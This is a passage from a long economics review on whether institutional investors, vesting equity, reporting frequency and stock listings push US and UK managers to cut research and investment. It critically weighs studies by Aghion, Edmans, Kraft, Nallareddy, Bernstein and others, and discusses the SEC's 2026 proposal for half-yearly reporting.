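Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, studied research spending and patents at 803 US companies from 1991 to 1999, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. At a given level of research, companies with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had about 7% more of these weighted patents. The same difference in ownership went with only about 2% more research spending.

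They suggest that institutions protect managers from bad luck. An ambitious project can fail even under a good chief executive, and the board may fire that executive if it can't tell bad luck from bad management. A large investor that studies the company can tell the difference, which makes the project less risky for the chief executive. Data on 249 large companies support this explanation. Boards were more likely to fire chief executives after profits fell, but the link was about four-fifths weaker where institutions owned more than a quarter of the shares.

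Aghion and colleagues then divided the institutions by Bushee's types, for the 659 companies with enough data.

| Type of institution | Change in weighted patents for 10 points more ownership | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | about +17% | Yes, at 5% |
| Dedicated | about +13% | Yes, at 5% |
| Quasi-indexer | about +1% | No |

Transient institutions thus did at least as well as dedicated ones, which surprised Aghion and colleagues. They suggest that an institution needs either a voice in the company or a credible threat to sell, and that quasi-indexers have neither.

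This finding does not contradict Bushee's, because the two studies measured different things. Aghion and colleagues held research spending constant and estimated how many patents companies get from a given amount of research, while Bushee studied whether companies cut the amount. Transient owners could cause both results if managers under pressure dropped their least productive projects, because patents per dollar would then rise while total research fell.

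Selection is a problem here too, because institutions may buy companies they expect to innovate. Aghion and colleagues addressed this by using additions to the S&P 500, which raise institutional ownership by about nine percentage points. The estimated effect of institutional ownership on patents became about four times larger. But most of the new owners were quasi-indexers, whose ownership has no link to patents in the table. When Aghion and colleagues excluded quasi-indexers, the estimate became implausibly large, implying that ten percentage points more ownership by other institutions would more than double a company's patents. The committee that picks companies for the S&P 500 also prefers large ones with good past performance, which may have been about to patent more anyway.

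### The case for frequent traders

Frequent trading could in principle make managers more patient. *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, 2009) models a large shareholder who investigates a company's long-run prospects and sells if they are poor. These trades move the share price towards the company's true value, so the price depends less on current profit. A manager who invests for the long run then doesn't have to wait years for the share price to reflect the investment.

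The model fits large shareholders better than it fits most transient institutions. Numeric Investors held an average of 0.4% of each company in its portfolio and had no stake above 5%, so it had little reason to spend money investigating any one company.

Jiang, John, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?*, nevertheless found some evidence for their conclusion that transient institutions encourage innovation by monitoring managers. In the usual comparison, companies with more transient ownership had fewer patents and fewer citations. The researchers then looked at times when transient owners were distracted by dramatic events in other industries in which they also held shares. Companies innovated less at these times, especially if few analysts were watching them. They should have innovated more if transient investors mainly put harmful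 pressure on managers.

The distraction test deals with selection better than a simple comparison of ownership, because the distracting events happen outside the company's own industry. Those events may still affect the company, though, since a crisis among its customers could both distract its investors and reduce the money it has for research. The test also concerns how closely existing owners watch the company, so it doesn't show what would happen if transient institutions replaced other shareholders.

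Short-horizon investors may also help companies change course. According to *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), Giannetti and Yu identified settings in which such investors made it easier for companies to adjust efficiently. For instance, a company whose main product is becoming obsolete should stop paying for research to improve it. This is consistent with evidence that short-horizon investors cause research cuts, because some of those cuts may be right.

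Aghamolla and colleagues studied selling pressure caused by a mutual fund scandal. In September 2003, US regulators began investigating mutual fund companies for letting favoured clients trade on unfair terms. Other customers withdrew their money, and the funds sold shares in companies that had no part in the scandal. Companies in which these funds held larger stakes became more likely to meet or narrowly beat the analyst consensus by cutting research. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' ownership raised the chance of this by 16 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 11%. Because the funds sold in response to withdrawals, their view of the companies' research can't easily explain the result. This makes it good evidence for one step in Bushee's argument, that managers respond to selling by cutting research.

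But the companies that made these cuts had better share returns over the next three years than similar companies. Aghamolla and colleagues conclude that the cuts signalled a sound business, much as Beyer and colleagues argued for little-known companies. In Aghamolla and colleagues' model, though, the cut still sacrifices worthwhile investment. The later returns don't show that the cuts were harmless, because a share price pushed down by forced selling should recover anyway.

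### Where the results conflict

Two disagreements remain after allowing for differences in what researchers measured. One concerns the simple correlation between transient ownership and patents. Aghion and colleagues found it to be positive, while Jiang and colleagues, before turning to distraction, found it to be negative. Holding research spending constant may explain part of the difference. If transient owners reduce research but companies get more from what is left, total patents could fall while patents per dollar rise. Aghion and colleagues also covered only the 1990s and only companies with at least one cited patent, which leaves out companies whose research had produced nothing.

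The studies also disagree about whether short-term investors cause the cuts. The Russell 2000 results suggest that they do, while the distraction results suggest that they make companies more innovative. Both could hold if short-term investors discourage spending in the year a company needs to reach its target but otherwise keep managers alert. However, nobody has yet applied the distraction test to the companies Bushee focused on, which could avoid a fall in profit by cutting research. If short-term investors cause the cuts, managers at these companies should cut less when those investors are distracted.

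## Executives whose shares are about to vest

Stein's model links short-termism to the shares managers expect to sell at today's price. Companies partly control when executives can sell by paying them in shares and options that vest only after several years. A share vests when the executive gains the right to keep it and sell it. An option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price, vests when the executive can first use it.

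Suppose a chief executive has 100,000 shares vesting this quarter, when the share price is $50. If the executive cuts research and the higher profit lifts the price by 2%, selling the shares brings in an extra $100,000. If the shares vested two years later, investors might by then have noticed the lack of new products, and the same cut could cost the executive money.

### Dates fixed years in advance

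The number of shares an executive owns is a poor measure of the temptation to cut research, because an executive who plans to keep those shares for ten years has a reason to protect research. Actual share sales are not a much better measure, because a chief executive who learns that the company's best project is failing may sell shares and cut research for that reason, without the sale causing the cut.

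Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, instead measured how much stock and how many options were due to vest in each quarter. Most grants take three to five years to vest in full, and companies largely set the schedule when they make the grant. Bad news about a project this spring therefore can't change how many shares vest in those months. Some shares vest only if the company reaches a profit target, so a research cut could trigger the vesting. The results held when Edmans and colleagues excluded these grants.

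The study covered 2,043 US companies from 2007 to 2010, excluding financial companies and utilities. The average chief executive had $785,000 of equity vesting per quarter, but in 62% of quarters nothing vested. The database recorded only the year of vesting, so the researchers inferred the quarter from the expiry dates of options and the months in which companies usually granted shares.

Executives sold more shares in quarters when more of their equity vested, but only about six cents' worth for each extra dollar that vested. Many executives evidently keep their shares after they vest, so vesting is only a rough guide to how much an executive cares about the current share price.

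### The size of the cut

Investment grew more slowly in quarters when more equity vested. The table shows the effect of an extra $2.3 million of vesting equity (one standard deviation) at a company with $856 million in assets, the sample median. Edmans and colleagues report the $1.8 million figure, and the other amounts were calculated by applying the same conversion to their estimates.

| Spending | Fall in that quarter | Fall over a year if spending stays lower |
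|---|---|---|
| Research | $0.12 million | $0.48 million |
| Capital spending | $0.18 million | $0.71 million |
| Research plus net spending on plant | $0.45 million | $1.8 million |

All three effects are significant at the 1% level. Edmans and colleagues say the $1.8 million is 11% of average investment, which is probably too high. An 11% share would mean that the average company invests only about 1.9% of its assets, but figures in their earlier draft, *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, imply that research alone averaged about 5.4%. The 1.9% is therefore probably a quarterly figure. If so, the cut within the quarter would be about 3% of that quarter's investment.

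The research cut is smaller still. If the median company spent 4% of its assets on research each year, the average that Cremers and colleagues found, the cut would be about 1.4% of its quarterly research budget. The earlier draft gave a larger estimate, 4.6% of average research spending, for a typical difference in how much equity chief executives sold. The true cut at companies that do research may also be larger than 1.4%, because the sample includes companies that reported no research spending.

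### Good news before a sale

More vesting also made companies more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the chance of meeting the consensus forecast, or beating it by up to one cent, by 4 percentage points. The average chance was 11.1%. More vesting did not reliably change the chance of beating the consensus by more than a cent.

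Edmans and colleagues suggest that chief executives tell investors about the higher profit early, so that they can sell their shares at a better price, but understate it slightly to avoid missing forecasts. In quarters with more vesting, companies issued more positive guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5% relative to the market around positive guidance. Chief executives sold an average of $958,000 of equity in the 20 trading days that followed, so the price rise was worth about $24,000 to them.

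Average-sized research cuts can't explain many of these narrow successes. At a company with 40 million shares, a cut of $0.12 million adds about 0.3 cents a share to pre-tax earnings, and cutting plant spending barely changes profit in the same quarter. Either a few companies cut much more than the average, or managers also used other methods, such as accounting choices.

A self-interested chief executive would also avoid doing much harm to the share price for a gain of $24,000. The average chief executive in the sample held another $5.7 million of unvested equity. If an investment cut eventually lowered the share price by more than about 0.4%, the loss on that equity would exceed the gain from selling early.

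### Options that vested early

In December 2004 the FASB adopted FAS 123-R, which required companies to deduct the value of stock options from profit. The standard also covered unvested options that companies had granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on these options by letting them vest before the standard took effect, and hundreds did. Ladika and Sautner (2020) used this episode in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* to test whether executives cut investment once they could sell their shares sooner.

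The 723 companies that brought vesting forward were not a random group. They saved an average of 23% of net income by doing so, according to Sautner (2016) in *Do top executives behave myopically?*. Many were probably growing fast and relied heavily on options. Ladika and Sautner therefore compared companies that had to adopt the standard at different times because their financial years ended on different dates. The standard applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended on 30 June had to comply from July 2005, but one whose year ended on 31 May had until June 2006. Most companies had chosen their year-ends long before. In a July 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner found that 10.7% of companies with the earlier deadline brought vesting forward in 2005, compared with 6% of the others.

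The change removed 78% of chief executives' incentives from unvested equity. Ladika and Sautner estimate that it led the median company that brought vesting forward to cut research and capital spending by a total of $14 million. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

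Sautner estimates the cut at 41% of the average investment rate before the rule, many times the effect in ordinary vesting quarters. A stronger response is to be expected when several years of restrictions disappear at once, but the method can also magnify small errors. Only about 5 in every 100 companies brought vesting forward in 2005 because of their earlier deadline, so the calculation assigns any difference in investment between the two groups to those few. If companies with the earlier deadline had invested $1 million less on average for an unrelated reason, the estimate would show a cut of about $21 million at each affected company.

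Ladika and Sautner checked for this and found no such difference in investment between the two groups in earlier years, so any distortion would have to have begun in 2005. That makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size, which also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2014 draft, the median company cut capital spending by $3 million, and the fall in research spending was not statistically significant (t = −1.62).

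The draft's weak result for research is consistent with Souder and Bromiley's (2017) argument that managers expect the stock market to welcome research spending but to react badly, at least at first, to capital spending. An executive about to sell shares would then have reason to cut capital spending and protect research. In line with this, Tong and Zhang found that investors punished companies that reported a profit only because they had cut research. The study of ordinary vesting quarters did find a reliable fall in research spending, but capital spending fell by more.

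The rule change may also have reduced investment by prompting executives to resign, even if it did not make them care more about the share price. Executives normally lose unvested options when they leave, so early vesting gave them less reason to stay. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* estimates that voluntary departures of chief executives rose from 5% to 21%, although Sautner had earlier estimated a rise from 6.9% to 11%. A company that expects a new chief executive may postpone large projects until that person arrives.

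The estimate applies only to companies whose decision depended on the deadline. Those companies were willing to change their executives' pay to protect reported profit, so they may also have been unusually willing to cut investment for the same purpose.

### Could boards have seen the decline coming?

If boards time shares to vest when they expect good projects to run out, research spending will fall in vesting quarters even if vesting doesn't lead executives to cut it. Boards do consider a company's stage of life when they set vesting schedules. Gopalan and colleagues found that executives' equity takes longer to vest at companies with more research and better growth prospects.

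But boards could have produced the results of Edmans and colleagues only by predicting a dip in a particular quarter several years ahead. When Edmans and colleagues counted only grants at least two years old, investment still fell. The size of the effect on research alone is unclear in that test because the printed estimate probably has a misplaced decimal point. It is 23 times the main estimate and doesn't fit with their estimate for research and capital spending combined.

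Companies could also produce this pattern without any foresight. A fast-growing company may grant many options in a good year, and its growth has often slowed by the time they vest. Edmans and colleagues allow for each company's usual growth, age and market value, which should remove much, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

Seasonal budgets could also explain the fall in spending. Most companies grant shares in the same month each year, so the shares tend to vest in the same quarter each year. If a company also tends to spend less in that quarter, vesting will seem to cause the fall. Edmans and colleagues adjusted for seasonal patterns common to all companies, but not for patterns particular to each one. Comparing each company's vesting quarter with the same quarter in years when less equity vested would separate the effect of vesting from that of the season.

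Ladika and Sautner largely avoid both problems, because the accounting rule, not the original schedule, determined when the options vested, and because they compared whole years. Both studies found a cut, and this agreement is more convincing because the studies have different weaknesses.

### Were the projects worth keeping?

A chief executive under pressure might cut wasteful projects first. Edmans and colleagues reasoned that an executive who was making the company more efficient would also reduce other costs. They found no change in sales growth, or in production or operating costs relative to sales. This is weak evidence that the cuts went beyond wasteful projects, since a manager can stop a hopeless research project without reducing other costs.

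The timing of later spending is more informative. Investment growth partly recovered over the next three quarters, although not reliably on every measure. This suggests that managers had not cut the projects because they were wasteful, since they would then have had little reason to restart them. But seasonal budgets would also produce a recovery, and if the projects were only delayed by a few months, shareholders may have lost little.

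The cuts were concentrated at companies with below-median institutional ownership. The estimated effect there was about six times as large as at other companies, where it was not statistically significant. This agrees with Bushee's finding that institutions as a whole discourage research cuts. On one of the two measures tested, cuts were also larger under older chief executives, who have less of their careers left in which a bad decision could hurt them.

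*The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) examined share buybacks and acquisitions, where later share returns give some sign of whether a decision destroyed value. When executives had more equity vesting, returns were worse for two to three years after buybacks and for four years after acquisitions. Executives with shares to sell therefore seem willing to make decisions that turn out badly for shareholders, but this does not establish that the research they cut was valuable.

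The 2014 draft by Ladika and Sautner has more direct evidence of harm. Shares in companies that brought vesting forward did about 14% worse than the stock market over the two years after 2005, after adjusting for risk. That loss is too large to come from the investment cuts alone. The median company had assets of about $500 million, and if its shares were worth a similar amount, 14% is $70 million, five times the highest estimate of the cut. Resignations may have contributed, as may whatever made these companies so anxious about their reported profit.

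### Chief executives about to leave

Before detailed vesting data were available, researchers looked for the same behaviour in chief executives close to retirement. These executives often earn bonuses based on current profit and will have left by the time today's research raises profit. In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that companies reduced research spending in their chief executives' final years.

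Later researchers had trouble confirming this. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, attributed the cuts to poor performance, which can lead a firm both to shrink its research budget and to replace its chief executive. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected cuts but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in the final years.

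Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, concluded that chief executives do not cut research as they approach retirement, and showed that the answer depends on the method. Most of the evidence for cuts came from comparing companies with older or longer-serving chief executives against other companies, which can differ in many other ways. An older chief executive may, for example, run an older company with less need for research.

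Boards may also prevent such cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that companies publish their research spending, so directors can see when it falls. It cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that, as an executive's retirement approaches, pay committees adjust contracts to discourage opportunistic cuts. Directors can anticipate a retirement years ahead and watch the research budget closely. They are less likely to notice a fall of 1% or 2% in a single quarter, which may be why researchers find cuts more consistently around vesting dates than before retirements.

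### Longer vesting periods

If vesting leads to research cuts, boards could make executives wait longer for their shares to vest. Edmans and colleagues suggest that companies could delay some vesting until after retirement, and spread vesting evenly over the year so that no single quarter matters much. But executives who must hold shares for longer bear more risk from events they can't control, and may demand higher pay.

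Longer vesting can even make short-termism worse. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) models a board that may replace the chief executive before the options vest. If dismissal means losing the options, a chief executive with many unvested options has a strong reason to favour projects that show results quickly. A board that wants both effort and long-run investment may therefore accept some short-termism, because the contract that would remove it costs more than the lost projects are worth.

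## Companies made to report more often

Boards can ease the pressure on executives by making their shares vest later, and regulators can try to ease it across a whole market by changing how often companies report profit. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 25 cents a share each quarter. It launches a product, which lowers profit to 20 cents in the first quarter and raises it to 30 cents in the second. If the company reports quarterly, it misses its first target by five cents. If it reports every six months, it reports the expected 50 cents. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, quote Paul Polman, who ended quarterly reports at Unilever as chief executive in 2009, as saying that managers there no longer discussed delaying a brand launch by a month or two to meet quarterly commitments.

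Research usually takes years to pay off, so it lowers profit in both half-yearly and quarterly reports. But more frequent reports give managers more dates on which they can miss a target, and less time to make up a shortfall in other ways. They also help investors notice waste and may make it cheaper for companies to raise money, so in theory reporting more often could either raise or lower investment.

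### Three changes in the US rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, began requiring annual reports in 1934, half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly reports in 1970. Many companies reported quarterly before the SEC required it. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed its companies to do so since the 1920s, and about 90% of its active domestic companies did by the mid-1950s. The smaller American Stock Exchange resisted quarterly reporting until 1962, when it began requiring it of new companies and urging existing ones to adopt it.

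Companies therefore had to change at different times, and many did not have to change. Kraft and colleagues identified 545 cases in which the SEC or an exchange pushed a company into reporting more often. They matched each one with a company of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly, then compared investment over the five years before and after the switch. The staggered dates make coincidence a less likely explanation for a fall in investment, because a recession in 1970 can't explain a fall after 1955 or 1962.

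| Companies that began reporting more often, relative to matched companies | Capital spending, % of assets | Growth in net fixed assets, % of assets |
|---|---|---|
| All 937 switches, including voluntary ones | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| The 545 forced switches | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Forced switches, matched within narrower industries | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Forced switches, also matched on past investment, profit and debt | −1.8 | −1.5 |

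All these falls are statistically significant. Capital spending averaged 8.6% of assets, so a fall of 1.8% of assets is a cut of about a fifth. The fall lasted at least five years, whereas the cuts that followed additions to the Russell 2000 reversed within a year, and those in vesting quarters partly reversed in that time. If managers had only postponed projects to get past a bad quarter, spending would have recovered, so these companies seem to have settled at a lower level of investment.

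Before the switch, the companies that had to change invested more than the matched companies, by about 1.4% of assets. Afterwards, the two groups invested about the same. Kraft and colleagues expected this, because the matched companies were already under quarterly pressure. But the same convergence would occur if the companies that had to switch were growing fast beforehand and slowed down as they matured.

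Several checks count against that explanation. Investment in the two groups had not begun to converge in the two years before the switch. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for each company's age and accumulated profits, or matched companies on past investment. However, some companies in the main sample may have chosen to switch rather than been forced to, because the sample includes companies that moved to quarterly reports from 1968, and the SEC did not propose the rule until September 1969. When the researchers left out these early movers, or the companies that had switched under pressure from the American Stock Exchange, the estimated falls in investment were between 1.7% and 2.4% of assets.

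### Lost projects or less waste

In the third to fifth years after companies switched to quarterly reports, their return on assets was 1.4 percentage points lower, relative to the matched companies, and their sales growth was 5.8 points lower. Return on assets should have risen if the switch had made managers stop wasting money. The sales result is less informative, because a company that invests less will probably grow more slowly whether or not the lost projects were good. The fall in return on assets is better evidence of harm, but these estimates don't adjust for age or growth prospects, and maturing companies would also have become less profitable.

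Kraft and colleagues also divided industries by how quickly capital spending raised profit. Investment fell by about 3% of assets in the slower industries, but they found no reliable fall in the faster ones. They also found no change in cash, inventories or the money customers owed, which pay off quickly. One would expect this pattern if managers feared that investors would judge slow projects too early.

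However, the division between fast and slow industries is rough. On average, an estimated 26% of an investment's six-year profit arrived in the first year, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. Shares between zero and 100% cannot vary that much, so some of the estimates must fall outside that range. The theory also doesn't fully explain why quarterly reporting would matter, since a project that takes three years to pay off looks disappointing in annual reports too. It may matter because investors see several poor quarterly results in a row before the first good one.

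*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* used an experiment to test how people playing managers invested under different reporting schedules. Frequent reports made them modestly more short-termist but did not reduce the overinvestment that occurred when reports were infrequent. The participants didn't face boards or auditors, but the result weakens the argument that investment fell in the US mainly because reporting curbed wasteful investment.

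### From plant to patents

The US study measures spending on buildings, machinery and other fixed assets because research spending is missing for more than 80% of the observations. The research figures that exist are also not comparable, because companies could record part of this spending as an asset before the accounting standard of 1974.

Because Kraft and colleagues measured investment in plant, their study is limited evidence about cuts made to hit an earnings target. A manager who is a few cents short gains little by cancelling a machine. They were also looking for companies that permanently gave up projects that were slow to pay off, not for last-minute savings. Research might suffer more than plant did, but that is an inference, and managers may hold back from cutting it because companies must now publish their research totals.

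In *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation*, Fu, Kraft and colleagues (2020) used patents as a closer measure of research. They counted the patents that companies applied for between 1951 and 1973 and later obtained. In 499 cases, a company had to report more often. From the three years before the change to the three years after, the number of patents these companies filed fell by 1.87 relative to similar companies in other industries that had not changed their reporting. Later citations to their patents fell by about 20, and the estimated market value of the patents fell by $1.76 million.

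The average company in the full sample filed about 6.5 patents a year, or 19 over three years, so the loss is roughly a tenth of that average. But the median company filed none. Only 491 of the 1,075 switches, forced and voluntary combined, involved a company that patented at all during the period, so the losses must have been concentrated in a minority of companies.

Companies that had switched voluntarily lost slightly more patents, 2.15 on average. Fu and colleagues think these companies faced the same pressure but expected enough benefit from reporting more often to make up for it. Companies may also tend to start reporting more often when their patenting is about to slow. This problem is less likely to affect the forced switches, and patents in the two groups had moved together before the switch. However, the patent study and the plant study are not fully independent, because Arthur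 Kraft worked on both and they use the same records of when companies changed.

Moving from annual to half-yearly reports had no statistically significant effect on patents, but moving to quarterly reports did. This suggests that the damage came from the move to quarterly reports, which is relevant to regulators considering a return to half-yearly ones. Fu and colleagues advise caution, because relatively few companies in their sample stopped at half-yearly reports.

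Fu and colleagues also looked at share prices. When the SEC announced its plan for quarterly reports in September 1969, shares in half-yearly reporters lost 1.0% relative to the market over three days, while those in quarterly reporters barely moved. In August 2018, President Trump tweeted that companies should stop reporting quarterly. Shares in companies with recent patents gained 0.6% over three days, and others gained 0.3%. The researchers conclude that quarterly reporting harms innovative companies more than it helps them. The 2018 difference is statistically significant, but it comes from a single date, and shares in technology companies often move together for unrelated reasons.

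### Britain's quarterly statements

A European Union directive required British companies to publish quarterly information for financial years beginning on or after 20 January 2007. In 2012 a British government review recommended ending this requirement, and in 2013 the EU dropped it, in both cases to reduce short-term pressure on executives. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, ended the requirement in the UK on 7 November 2014.

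Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, studied both changes. For the first, they compared companies that had to begin quarterly reporting with those that already did it by choice, using 4,079 annual results from non-financial companies from 2005 to 2010. Capital spending fell from 6% to 5% of assets at the companies that had to switch, but it also fell from 7% to 5% at the others, as one might expect in a financial crisis. Research spending stayed at about 6% of assets in the first group and 8% in the second.

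After adjusting for differences between companies and years, Nallareddy and colleagues found that more frequent reporting had no significant effect on capital spending, plant, research or intangible assets such as patents and brands. The result was the same when they replaced the crisis years with 2011 to 2013, and in biotechnology and oil, where investments take a long time to pay off. Because this study measures research spending directly, it is more relevant to research cuts than the US study of plant.

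By October 2016, after the duty to report quarterly had ended, only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped. Energy companies and companies that had not given investors guidance were more likely to stop. People in the industry told the researchers that companies kept reporting because they already had the systems to produce the reports and feared that investors would take silence as a sign of trouble. Some also wanted to control their own news, since analysts can draw conclusions about a silent company from the quarterly results of its US competitors.

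The companies that stopped did not invest more than those that continued. This test is weak because it covers only 45 companies and compares 2014 with a single later year. A manager who felt free to start a five-year research programme might not have spent much on it by then. The companies had also chosen to stop, perhaps because business was poor. Falling oil prices hurt energy companies in 2015, which could hide any increase in investment that less frequent reporting caused.

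### Reports without profit figures

The British rule required much less than the American one. A company had to explain important events and describe its financial position in general terms, but did not have to publish its quarterly profit. Many companies that had been publishing sales and profit stopped once the regulator accepted a written description instead.

| Share of British companies in the sample | 2005 | 2010 |
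|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports with both sales and profit | 16% | 8% |
| Quarterly reports without both figures | 14% | 92% |
| Guidance on future sales or profit | 28% | 50% |

Nallareddy and colleagues read the reports of 100 randomly chosen companies for 2010. Only 10 included both an income statement and a balance sheet. Another 47 gave neither sales nor profit but gave other figures, such as industry measures, and 36 contained only descriptions. If a company doesn't publish quarterly profit, it can't miss a quarterly profit target, so managers have little reason to cut research to meet one. Kraft and colleagues give this as the reason the British rule did not reduce investment.

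Nallareddy and colleagues tested this explanation by looking only at companies that published both sales and profit, and still found no fall in investment. But very few of the companies that had to switch to more frequent reporting published both, accounting for only 66 of the 1,525 annual observations between 2008 and 2010. That is probably too few to detect anything but a large effect.

The companies used for comparison also changed what they reported. Among those that had reported quarterly by choice, the share publishing both sales and profit fell from 52% to 19%. If publishing quarterly profit discourages investment, these companies should have invested more as their reports became vaguer. The companies that had to switch would then have appeared to invest less by comparison, but they did not. The British result is therefore some evidence against a large effect even from full quarterly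 accounts, although the financial crisis makes a modest response hard to detect.

Ernstberger and colleagues had reported that the European rule did increase real earnings management, but Nallareddy and colleagues dispute this. The earlier study's database fills gaps by splitting half-yearly profit into two equal quarters, so it can show quarterly figures for companies that never published any. The estimated manipulation was also more than one and a half times the companies' earnings, which is implausibly large, like the spending cuts in Roychowdhury's results. When Nallareddy and colleagues collected the British reporting dates by hand and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

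### Other differences between the two countries

The most important difference is probably what the reports contained, but the companies' earlier reporting also differed. Before 2007, British companies already published half-yearly results and issued trading statements when something important happened, while some of the American companies had reported only once a year. Quarterly accounts were a much larger change for those American companies, though still a smaller one than listing on a stock exchange.

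The effect of quarterly reporting could have grown or shrunk in the decades between the two cases. Kraft and colleagues argue that investors and managers have become more focused on short-term share prices since 1970, so quarterly reports might now do more harm than their estimates suggest. Nallareddy and colleagues also point to more active shareholders and shorter terms for chief executives. But if managers already face analysts, activist funds and daily comment on the share price, one more report may add little pressure. Quarterly reporting could then do more total harm today while a change in the rules has less effect.

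Guidance may have replaced part of the pressure that reports create. The share of British companies giving guidance rose from 31% in 2007 to 50% in 2010, and about 95% of their forecasts covered a full year. Companies often gave a forecast at the start of the year and confirmed or revised it in their quarterly statements. Managers could therefore still feel bound to an annual profit figure, but they had longer to reach it.

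Accounting rules could also have protected research. British listed companies have used international accounting standards since 2005, and Fu and colleagues note that these standards allow companies to record development costs as an asset. Managers therefore have less reason to cut development than they would under US rules. This would help explain why British research spending held up, but not why spending on plant did.

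Singapore, like Britain, is an exception to the US pattern. Fu and colleagues cite a study that found no fall in capital spending when companies there began quarterly reporting. The evidence that frequent reporting reduces investment therefore comes mainly from American companies half a century ago, and the more recent evidence does not support it.

### The SEC's proposal to allow half-yearly reports

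On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting US companies replace their three quarterly reports, on Form 10-Q, with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. They would still file an annual report. According to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026), the new form would require the same kinds of information as Form 10-Q, including auditor-reviewed accounts. A company would choose half-yearly reporting by ticking a box on its annual report and could not change that choice until its next annual report. Companies that left the box blank would continue to report quarterly.

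Supporters of the change have made two arguments. In September 2025 President Trump called for half-yearly reports so that managers could concentrate on running companies for the long term. The US studies of plant and patents support this argument, and Kraft and colleagues wrote that their results favoured the European decision to drop the quarterly requirement. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, instead emphasised flexibility and encouraging companies to list their shares and stay listed. His argument depends more on the cost of reporting than on whether reporting causes research cuts.

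The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, opposes the proposal. It argues that since Britain and the EU ended the requirement, companies there have not gained higher valuations or raised money more easily, and investors have faced more surprises and less analyst coverage. The British study supports the point about analysts, since companies that stopped quarterly reporting were more likely to lose coverage. The council also notes that the SEC expects a company to save only about $198,000 a year in direct compliance costs by switching.

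One critic, Shivaram Rajgopal, worked on both the British study and the 2003 survey of executives. In an article that the Council of Institutional Investors quotes, he argues that voluntary earnings releases can't replace Form 10-Q because they have no independent review and carry less legal liability. His concern about the figures' reliability doesn't conflict with the survey's finding that executives would give up good projects to meet a target, since quarterly reports could both inform investors and tempt managers to cut research.

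The effect on research spending depends largely on whether companies would stop publishing quarterly profit or only stop filing the form. Cohen and colleagues expect many of those that switch to continue quarterly earnings releases, at least at first, so that they can keep talking to investors and raise money when they need it. Some must also prepare quarterly figures for lenders or other regulators. If the releases continued, analysts would still forecast quarterly profit and managers would still have a target to hit. Smaller companies are the most likely to give up quarterly figures altogether, so any relief would probably come to them first.

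Zach writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (2026) that no federal rule proposal has ever generated as much opposition as the SEC's proposal on half-yearly reporting. The SEC had not finished posting the comments when it last updated its page on the rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), on 31 July. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November. That day, Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms.

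## Companies before and after listing on a stock exchange

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it gains outside shareholders, has to publish quarterly reports, and usually attracts analysts who forecast its profit. If these pressures lead managers to cut hidden investment, research should suffer after a listing. But a listing also brings in money, lets staff sell shares that were hard to sell before, and lets the company pay for acquisitions with its own shares. Companies also choose when to list, and if they do so just after a breakthrough, their next inventions would probably be less impressive even without the listing.

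### Listings that a falling market stopped

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed the timing problem by studying only companies that had applied to list in the United States. After applying, a company markets its shares to investors and can still withdraw, as about a fifth do. Companies that withdraw may be weaker than those that go ahead, so Bernstein used changes in the NASDAQ share index over the two months after each application. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw but should have little to do with the quality of their research.

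In a 2011 draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein explains the method with three types of company. The table adds invented scores for the quality of the companies' later patents, set so that listing lowers the score by 0.5.

| Company | If the market rises | If the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (3 if private) | Lists, scores 2.5 | Lists, scores 2.5 |
| Middling (2 if private) | Lists, scores 1.5 | Withdraws, scores 2 |
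| Weak (1 if private) | Withdraws, scores 1 | Withdraws, scores 1 |
| Average score | 1.67 | 1.83 |

The average patent score is 0.17 lower when the market rises than when it doesn't. One company in three lists only because of the rise, so listing must have lowered that company's score by 0.5. Comparing companies that list with those that withdraw wrongly suggests that listing improves patents, because those that list average 2.17 and those that withdraw average 1.33.

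Bernstein's draft covers 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew. All had patents and filed to list between 1985 and 2003. Companies that faced the worst 25% of market conditions for their year were about 11 percentage points less likely to complete the listing. The method therefore attributes any later difference in patents to the roughly one company in nine whose listing depended on market conditions, which magnifies small errors, as in Ladika and Sautner's study of early vesting. Bernstein found no difference in patent quality when comparing listed and withdrawn companies without using market movements, so the result depends on the method.

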